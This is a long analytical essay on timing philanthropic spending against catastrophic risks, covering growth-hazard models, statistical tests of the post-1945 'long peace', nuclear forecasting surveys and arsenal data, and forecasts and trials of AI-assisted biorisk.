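Here dA/dt is the speed of technological progress, so dividing by it gives the time spent at each level of technology. If the world takes a hundred years to pass through a range of levels where the hazard is 0.2% a year, the summed hazard is 20%. At twice the speed, it takes fifty years and the sum is 10%.

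A temporary acceleration of technological progress would lower the risk over the whole of history, as long as the technology reached by the end of it leads on to safety. People living through the acceleration might see only that the hazard was rising faster than before. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and a temporary acceleration has no effect on the odds. Stopping progress altogether also makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

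The argument has two weaknesses, which its proponents acknowledge. It gives no reason to believe that advanced technology will be safe, and it applies only when all technologies speed up together. A funder can usually do better by choosing which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, for example by paying for vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer.

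### How wealth could make risk rise and then fall

To explain why risk might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The hazard is

h = cA^α x^β

where c is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The hazard rises with technology if x stays the same, and falls if people consume a smaller share. At first the planner sacrifices nothing, because people are poor and badly want the extra consumption. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more. Eventually safety becomes worth paying for, and the hazard turns down. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that income inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Some of them see the same pattern in pollution.

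Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption grows. If the value of another dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption, γ must be greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard still declines, but only in proportion to 1/t, so the total hazard over time is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take from the macroeconomic literature.

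Their simulation starts in 1949 and has a hazard of 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks around the middle of this century at a little under 0.2% a year, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters, including the date of the peak, to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts.

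The simulation is still useful for thinking about timing because its hazard rises at 2% a year but in the long run falls at only 0.4%. Less than a tenth of the remaining summed hazard comes before the peak. Waiting until the peak to buy a permanent proportional cut in the hazard would therefore lose less than a tenth of the cut's effect, far less than would be lost if the dangerous period ended abruptly.

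The formula implies that moving a dollar from consumption to temporary protection lowers the hazard by βh/C. In the simulation, h and C grow at the same rate until the peak, so a dollar buys the same reduction in any year before the peak and less and less afterwards. A funder with money to invest would do best to save most of her spending on temporary protection for the years around the peak, if she knew when it would come.

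She might also start spending on safety before the planner does. The planner in the simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a lower discount rate has much the same effect on policy as greater wealth. A funder who rejects such discounting should therefore find safety worth buying while society still spends too little on it.

Thorstad calls an earlier version of this model one of the best arguments for a time of perils. One of his two objections to it is that it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas people worry mostly about technology. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, but the model also assumes that β is greater than α, so that growing productive capacity can always lower the hazard without anybody consuming less. Thorstad's example of asteroids shows how that could fail. Defending the Earth requires the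 ability to deflect asteroids, and Ord thinks that ability could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. If β is not greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls towards zero.

The second objection is that real societies are not optimal planners. Safety benefits everybody, so each country would prefer others to pay for it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of the paper, also argued that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting richer does not remove that fear. If this is right, wealth alone will not reduce the hazard, and a funder who waits for richer governments to take over could wait a long time.

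### When faster growth makes catastrophe more likely

Growth can increase the total risk if safety policy does not respond to it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, policies improve on a fixed schedule while technology becomes more dangerous. If growth is slow enough, the summed hazard is finite and humanity may survive, but faster growth makes the sum infinite and survival impossible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that accelerating growth raises the hazard in a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to limit existential risk. When the equivalent of γ in that model is above 1, a planner will accept very little extinction risk, however much faster the economy would grow.

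Transition risk can also reverse the result. Suppose the danger comes from making discoveries, and that the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. When ζ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed has no effect on the total risk. Faster progress lowers the total when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1, because discoveries are then more dangerous when they come close together. If a planner is already paying for safety and responds optimally, the threshold increases from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1). The increase relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

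State and transition risk together can produce a safest speed of technological progress. Suppose a stretch of technology takes 1/g years to cross at speed g, with a state hazard of s a year and a transition hazard of kg² a year. The total risk is s/g + kg, which is lowest when g = √(s/k). If there is any state risk, the safest speed is above zero, and quadrupling the state risk doubles that speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this point more weight in the December 2025 version of their paper, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, and that consumption and safety do not conflict when growth is below that rate.

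2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure" to danger. This claim is much too strong, because growth in the model lowers risk largely by leading people to regulate dangerous technology strictly sooner. The 2024 version says that it is not an argument against such regulation, and it supports measures that reduce risk without slowing much other progress. Most philanthropic spending on risk goes to measures of this kind.

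### Expecting catastrophe can weaken the incentive to prevent it

The planner will pay less for safety if catastrophe is likely anyway, because the future then has a lower expected value. *The Paradox of Doom* describes this feedback loop, in which acknowledging a risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. Thorstad's result is similar, but the effect is easier to see over a human lifetime when the planner is impatient.

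Suppose a planner discounts for impatience at 2% a year and otherwise values every year equally. With a constant hazard h, the future is worth 1/(0.02 + h) years, which is about 48 years if the hazard is 0.1% and 25 if it is 2%. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk for one year is therefore worth about half as much to a planner who believes the hazard is 2% as to one who believes it is 0.1%.

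However, removing the hazard permanently would make the future worth 50 years in both cases, a gain of about 2 years for the planner who believes the hazard is 0.1% and 25 for the one who believes it is 2%. Belief in a high risk weakens the incentive to buy a little temporary safety but greatly strengthens the incentive to end the danger. Whether the paradox applies to a funder therefore depends on whether she thinks anything she could pay for would help end the danger.

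## Great-power war and nuclear weapons

War is one of the few threats with a long enough record to test whether its hazard has stayed constant. No war on the scale of the two world wars has occurred since 1945, a period scholars call the "long peace". Either such wars have become less likely, or the danger has stayed the same and the world has been lucky. Nobody can yet tell which is true from the record of wars alone, and finding out could take another century.

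### Clauset's test of the long peace

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether an unchanging process could have produced the long peace. He used the Correlates of War data, a standard academic list of wars. It contains 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and each killed at least 1,000 people in battle. On average, a war started every 1.91 years. The deadliest was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths.

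His model combines two ideas from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English polymath who studied the statistics of war in the first half of the twentieth century. The first is that wars start at random, with the same chance every year however long ago the last one began. The second is that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, puts α at about 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that α, wars that reach a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that reach ten times that size.

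Averages are a poor guide to quantities that follow a power law. If Americans' heights followed one with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. You could meet a great many people before meeting the tallest. Similarly, a long run of small wars is normal even if the danger of an enormous one has not changed.

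Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, about one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003. But ten of the 19 began between 1914 and 1939, so the contrast depends heavily on what one compares the long peace with:

| Period | Large wars | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
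| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The post-war period was far calmer than the era of the world wars, but only a little calmer than the ninety years before it.

To see how unusual this pattern is, Clauset simulated many alternative histories, keeping the starting years of all 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the sizes in the record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a burst as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939. If the process that generates wars is unchanging, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century, or roughly one such war every 161 years.

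The 62% figure covers a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who already had a reason to think 1945 was a turning point, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, would ask about that specific stretch. At the record's average rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in a given 64-year period is about 15%. The long peace is therefore somewhat surprising, but not enough to show that anything changed.

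Clauset then extended the simulations into the future to find how long the post-war pattern would have to last before 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars. He found that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years, or only a few decades less if no large war at all had started after 2003. He told the magazine Nautilus that a model that included where wars took place, who fought in them and why might shorten that time somewhat.

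In Clauset's model, the chance of a large war next year is the same after sixty quiet years as after ten violent ones. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes him as writing that the long peace "has simply balanced the books" after the earlier violence, but this is misleading if people take it to mean that a violent period makes a quiet one more likely.

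### How little 80 quiet years can show

A calculation shows why the wait is so long. Suppose the yearly hazard of a war on the scale of the world wars is either 1% or 0.5%. The chance of 80 years without such a war is 45% if the hazard is 1% and 67% if it is 0.5%, so those 80 years shift the odds towards the lower hazard by a factor of only 1.5. Someone who initially thought both hazards equally likely should now put 60% on the lower one, which reduces their expected hazard from 0.75% to 0.70%. Starting from even odds, it would take about 600 years without such a war to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower hazard.

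Larger differences in the hazard are easier to detect, but there is a limit to what 80 quiet years can show:

| Higher hazard | Factor in favour of 0.5% | In favour of 0.1% | In favour of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2% a year | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The years without another great-power war support the hypothesis that such wars have become impossible only 2.2 times as strongly as they support a hazard of 1%. Whether our survival counts as evidence makes little difference here, because a war like the two world wars would leave billions of people alive to record it.

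The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar argument. According to Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries and treated this as a 2% chance each year. He concluded that it would take 150 years without one to establish a trend towards peace. At 2% a year, the chance of going 150 years without a systemic war is just under 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the chance of going 70 years without one is 24%.

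A funder has no reason to use that threshold. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) object in *On the Decline of War* that it makes the evidence look worthless for a hundred years and then suddenly decisive. In their example, each new war has a 0.6% chance of becoming as large as the First World War, which is roughly how often wars did before 1945. One of their datasets contains 212 wars since then, none of them that large. If the chance were still 0.6%, the probability of such a run would be 28%. After another 212 wars without one that large, or about seventy more years at the same pace, it would be below 10%. Each smaller war adds a little evidence that the world has become safer, and a funder can adjust her estimate gradually.

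### The case that war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that human violence has declined over the long run. Scholars on his side of the debate cite the number of wars, but also causes of the decline, including the spread of democracy, peacetime alliances, trade and international organisations. Someone who has good reason to believe that trade makes war less likely doesn't have to rely on the number of wars since 1945. However, Clauset points out that the same reasoning implies war becomes more likely when alliances break up, democracies become autocracies and economic ties weaken.

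Whether war appears to have declined depends partly on the unit of measurement. Pinker emphasises deaths relative to population, whereas Clauset uses absolute numbers of wars and deaths. There are nearly ten times as many states as there were two centuries ago, so the number of pairs of states that could fight has risen almost a hundredfold. A steady number of wars per year would therefore mean a fall of well over 90% in the rate per pair. Similarly, a steady number of deaths becomes a falling rate when divided by a growing world population. Clauset objects that dividing by world population in effect assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent.

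Spagat and van Weezel argue that deaths per 100,000 people are still the right unit for asking how likely an average person is to die in a war. Switching to that unit strengthened the evidence for a decline, but the decline was still not statistically significant. They could reject the hypothesis of no change only after they also moved the suspected turning point from 1945 to 1950 and included civil wars as well as wars between states. Datasets of 574 and 474 wars led to the same conclusion.

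That is real evidence that war has become less deadly for the average person, though it passed the test only with particular choices at several points in the analysis. It is weaker evidence about the danger of a war between great powers, because most of the added wars are civil wars, which have different causes and are rarely among the very largest. Spagat and van Weezel accept that their result doesn't refute Clauset's, since the risk per person could have changed while the absolute sizes of wars kept following the same pattern. They also point out that the data would look the same if wars with more than five million battle deaths had become extremely rare after 1945. The record so far can neither confirm nor rule out that change, which is the one a funder most wants to know about.

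The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb are more sceptical. They collected data on 565 wars, going back to Boudicca's rebellion against the Romans in the first century, and found no evidence that the risk had changed. Spagat and van Weezel say that Cirillo and Taleb refused to let other researchers examine the data, so nobody can check the result. A test over such a long period could also miss a recent change. For example, a coin that lands heads on 50% of 500 flips and 30% of the next 65 lands heads about 48% of the time overall, which is close to the result expected from a fair coin.

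Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes a finding from Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* that, excluding the world wars, the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Ohio State University's Mershon Center reports that he found any apparent fall in the deadliness of war to be within the normal range of variation. If the rate of new conflicts did fall, it did so around 1990, too recently for us to infer much from the absence of a world war since then.

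Clauset suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the global total unchanged. A funder could then be right that great-power wars have become less likely even though the worldwide figures show no trend, but she would be basing that belief on even fewer wars than the worldwide figures include.

### What nuclear experts and forecasters expect

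Because the record of wars is so uninformative, researchers have also asked people to estimate the risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events) for the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked both groups for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

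The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is constant. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Those who gave higher figures mentioned conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave lower figures mostly cited deterrence and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

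In a 2022 forecasting tournament, twelve nuclear experts gave a median probability of 1% that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were lower, but both groups' figures imply almost the same risk every year. Earlier surveys don't show whether the danger is growing, because each covered a different event.

Experts in the 2024 survey also estimated how particular events would change their forecasts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 and thought that an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Someone who held both views and started from the 5% estimate would put the risk at 11.5% with an invasion and about 2.8% without one. More than half of the total risk would then be in the quarter of futures where China invades. By 2030, they could learn much more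 from whether China had invaded than from 80 years without a world war. However, the experts' estimates describe a correlation, and an invasion could be a sign of worsening relations as well as a cause of nuclear war.

For six policies, Williams and colleagues asked for the causal effect alone. They also asked how likely each policy was to be put in place, and how likely it would be if a nonprofit received $500 million to campaign for it. The medians were:

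| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: experts | The same: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Reviews of how accidental or mistaken use could happen | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Shared rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
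| Nuclear test ban ratified by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty against producing more fissile material | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |

Experts thought that all six together would halve the risk, and superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42%. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate that spending $500 million on the communications network would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.125 percentage points on the experts' figures and 0.012 on the superforecasters'. These estimates differ tenfold mostly because the two groups disagree about how large the risk is to begin with. But both groups ranked the network first when asked where the money should go, so a funder can use that advice without deciding which group is right about the level of risk.

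### Why estimates of escalation differ so much

The survey asked about the whole world over two decades, whereas Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of specific crises. At three workshops in 2024, 36 participants, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters, considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further steps: 100 more deaths, the adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, the adversary using a nuclear weapon in the region, the United States using one, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

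In one of the China scenarios, the estimates for that final step differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant would expect an all-out nuclear war after eleven seconds, and another would expect to wait more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The estimates differ this much partly because people have to multiply several uncertain numbers, so modest disagreements about each step become much larger disagreements about the outcome. For example, a 10% chance at each of the five steps gives one in 100,000 overall, while a 1% chance at each gives one in ten billion.

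Participants were also more confident about how escalation would happen than their spoken comments suggested. On average, their estimates implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would come about through the sequence of steps they thought most likely, out of sixteen possible. But for every scenario, they chose at least five different sequences between them as the most likely. Unlike earlier studies, the pilot found no relationship between participants' expertise and how likely they thought escalation was.

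The pilot was more useful for finding weak points. The Carnegie Endowment calculated how much a small reduction in the chance of each step would lower the chance of all-out war, and the ranking was fairly consistent across the three workshops. The later steps ranked as the most valuable to prevent, but participants struggled to name practical ways of preventing them. An early nuclear alert looked more manageable. Participants estimated that if an adversary put its forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Governments have experience with such alerts, so managing them is a more promising target for a funder than controlling a nuclear war after it has begun.

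### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Recent evidence on nuclear arsenals suggests that the danger is growing, although the total number of weapons is still falling slightly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. A year earlier, there were 12,241 warheads, of which 3,912 were deployed, according to *SIPRI*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The institute expects the long decline in the total to reverse in the coming years, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster.

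New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. SIPRI's Matt Korda says in Watson's *«Jeder Nuklearstaat baut sein Atomwaffenarsenal aus»*, a Swiss news report, that the two countries could in theory add many hundreds of warheads to their existing missiles and aircraft. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. According to Forsal.pl's *Niepokojące dane o arsenałach nuklearnych. Chiny rosną w siłę*, a Polish report on SIPRI's findings, France has announced that it will increase its stockpile and stop publishing its size. If more countries stop publishing the size of their stockpiles, outsiders will find it harder to track even warhead numbers, the most easily counted part of the trend.

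SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, told AFP that nuclear risks are rising even though there are fewer weapons. He may well be right, but nobody has measured how much the expiry of a treaty or another hundred deployed warheads changes the annual chance of war. Larger arsenals would clearly make a full nuclear war worse, but their effect on how often wars start is much less clear. The forecasts of 5% and 1% date from 2024, before New START expired, so people might give higher figures today.

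### When to spend if the trend stays hidden

A funder who waited for statistical proof would take on a great deal of risk. Even if the chance of a very large war is only 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years is 39%. Clauset's shortest estimate of the wait is about a hundred years, and the proof would show only that the post-war period had been safer than the time before it.

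She can do nearly as well without knowing the trend. In the earlier fifty-year example, where the hazard rises or falls fivefold, the best plan under diminishing returns spends two thirds of the temporary-protection budget in the first 25 years if the hazard is falling and one third if it is rising. If she cannot tell which and splits the money equally between the two halves, the result is equivalent to losing about 6% of her budget. Following the plan for the wrong trend is equivalent to losing 21%. Knowing the direction would therefore be useful but not worth decades of waiting, at least for changes of this size.

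She could reasonably conclude from the evidence from 2026 that the hazard is more likely to rise than fall. But even if she were 75% confident that it would rise, she should still spend about 42% of the budget in the first twenty-five years, before allowing for investment returns. She would have to be nearly certain to justify saving two thirds of the budget for later.

A funder has a stronger reason to pay early for measures that last. If the nuclear risk stays level until 2045, a communications network that opens in 2035 instead of 2030 misses a third of the risk between 2030 and 2045. The network also has to exist before the crisis in which leaders need it. If an invasion of Taiwan doubled the risk, a funder who had saved her money could pay for emergency diplomacy, but she could not get nine nuclear-armed governments to agree on a secure network and build it within a few weeks.

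## Engineered pandemics

No pandemic has been confirmed to come from an engineered pathogen, so there is even less history to go on than for wars, where the record is short but includes two world wars. Natural outbreaks mostly show how often animal viruses spread to people, which has little to do with how often somebody will build a virus and release it. Bioterrorist attacks have also been very rare, as Righetti notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

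That rarity reflects what people could build in the past and how few could build it, and both are changing. In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, the biologist Jeff Coller describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to generate hundreds of new virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. They infect bacteria and cannot infect people, but a risk estimate based on twentieth-century outbreaks would not account for this technique.

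### From knowledge to an epidemic

For an engineered epidemic to happen, somebody has to want to cause one, know how to make a dangerous virus, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and get past the people trying to stop them, and then the virus has to spread. The chances of these steps multiply together, so the hazard stays low as long as any one of them is tiny.

Righetti estimates them for a "lone wolf" attack, by a single person or a very small group. The model takes the number of people at each level of scientific training and multiplies it by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not get caught, the chance that such a person tries in a given year, and the chance (about 20%) that an attack grows into an epidemic. Righetti then compares the baseline with a future in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and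 also helps attackers plan.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because many of the newly capable people have only an undergraduate degree in science. Righetti thinks people with only that degree are less likely to attempt an attack than laboratory biologists with doctorates, and estimates that about one in three million of those biologists would try each year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower median estimates of the chance of an epidemic, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

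The ranges are so wide that both columns include a risk of 1% a year. The direction of change is easier to defend than the level of risk, because as more people become able to engineer a pandemic, there will be more attempts unless fewer of them want to try or defences improve.

AI does less to remove the need for materials. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks commentary by a bioengineering researcher, argues that people using AI tools will still need access to vital parts of the biology supply chain to manufacture viruses. A bill before the US Senate would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Coller supports the bill but warns that screening would only have to fail once. Laboratory skill may also matter less in future. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that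 automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London worries more about states and organisations with experienced scientists and secure laboratories than about novices, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek news report on a warning from the head of the British security service. AI would strengthen the expertise these groups already have. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists in unnamed countries had tried to use its chatbot for research that might involve dangerous viruses or toxins. Studies of novices would miss any increase in risk from such groups.

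### How forecasters expect AI to change the risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

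Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. Some months later, the institute surveyed a panel of different people, using a slightly wider definition of the event, and the median was still 0.3%. Neither panel contradicted itself, but a funder should not treat 1.5% as the current risk just because AI has passed the test.

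The experts' estimates also suggested that safeguards could offset about nine tenths of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.

But the forecast also assumed that companies would keep the most advanced models proprietary. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) thinks it unlikely that anyone can prevent access to open models that lack strong guardrails. However, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article from MIT Technology Review, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

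### A trial with 153 novices

Scale Labs, a partner in one study of on-screen tests, reports that non-experts with AI outperformed a group limited to internet search and, on several benchmarks, trained experts. Such tests cannot show whether a novice could do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined that question in a laboratory.

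They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

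Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When each hypothesis is fitted as closely as possible to the nine successes, the result is only about 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, and about 6 times as likely as under a tripling.

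A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Participants had an equipped laboratory and supplies, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and developers have since released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

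The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate of novices with AI was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But they had underestimated how quickly AI's scores on the virology test would rise and overestimated how soon novices could make use of its help, so there is little reason to trust their forecast of a gradual increase.

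### Clancy's model of a more dangerous period

Clancy, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science would still be worthwhile if it also brought forward the ability to engineer deadly viruses. In his model, the risk of dying in an engineered pandemic jumps on some future date and stays high until the world changes fundamentally. He derived the sizes of the jump from a forecasting tournament:

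| Yearly risk | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Death from an engineered pandemic, before the jump | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| The same, after the jump | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| Increase used in the model | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |

The superforecasters' increase is equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 about every 48 years, and the experts' increase is equivalent to one about every two and a half years. Clancy judged the forecasts consistent with a jump around 2037 or 2038, roughly 15 years after he first drafted the report.

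The model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. A pause delays the jump in risk by a year but also delays gains in health and income. Clancy assumes that new science takes 74 years to benefit the average person in the world, whereas a dangerous virus could spread everywhere within months.

If the jump is 15 years away, science does more good than harm as long as the increase in risk is below 0.1545% a year. If the jump comes next year, the limit is 0.132%. The delay raises the limit by about 17%.

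The effect is this small because the delay only moves the extra dangerous year further into the future. Clancy discounts later benefits by 2% a year for the chance that past trends stop being a useful guide. At that rate, a 14-year delay reduces the dangerous year's weight by about a quarter, but population growth and rising incomes cancel nearly half of that reduction. The loss is then about 14% smaller, so the risk could be about a sixth larger before science does net harm.

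Both groups' estimates are well below either limit, so the date hardly affects Clancy's conclusion about deaths. But counting the risk of extinction can make faster science not worthwhile. At the experts' estimate of about 0.023% a year, this happens if humanity's future after the current era is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of life at today's level. At the superforecasters' far lower rate, that future would have to be worth more than about 20,000 to 90,000 years.

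The 17% applies only to the decision to speed up science. A funder buying temporary protection still needs to know when the jump comes. On the experts' figures, a programme that halves the risk for ten years would prevent about six times as many expected deaths if it ran after the jump instead of before it. On the superforecasters' figures, it would prevent twice as many.

### Why some defences have to start early

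She is unlikely to learn this from outbreaks. Clancy also used the tournament to estimate the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, assuming that neither AI nor another catastrophe transforms the world first:

| | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

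Twenty years without such a pandemic would barely help her judge whether the risk has risen from 0.18% to 0.41%, as the experts expect, because it would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.05. She would learn much more from repeating the laboratory trial with newer models, though only about novices. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, urges governments to build several layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become undeniably advanced.

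Starting late is risky because defences against engineered pandemics take time to build. A detection network needs sites, laboratories and trained staff, a stockpile needs factories, and cleaner indoor air requires work building by building. Starting early is less wasteful when the defences last. A ventilation system finished five years before the danger rises will still work afterwards, although the early start adds maintenance costs and forgoes investment returns. Stockpiles last less well because medicines expire, and they may not work against a new virus.

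Coller recalls that scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine candidate within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the first doses came at the end of the year, even though the US government had bought manufacturing capacity before anyone knew when a vaccine would be ready. He wants a permanent programme of this kind, which might sit unused for decades. The Group of Seven has endorsed a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days, but he fears that an engineered virus could already have spread around the world by then.

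The main argument for waiting is that technology may make defences cheaper or better. Clancy also shows that research funding tends to rise after health crises. Funding for the US institute that studies infectious diseases grew sharply in response to AIDS and again when the government feared bioterrorism, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. If a funder waits, governments may pay for much of the work, though for AIDS and Covid-19 funding increased only after people had started dying.

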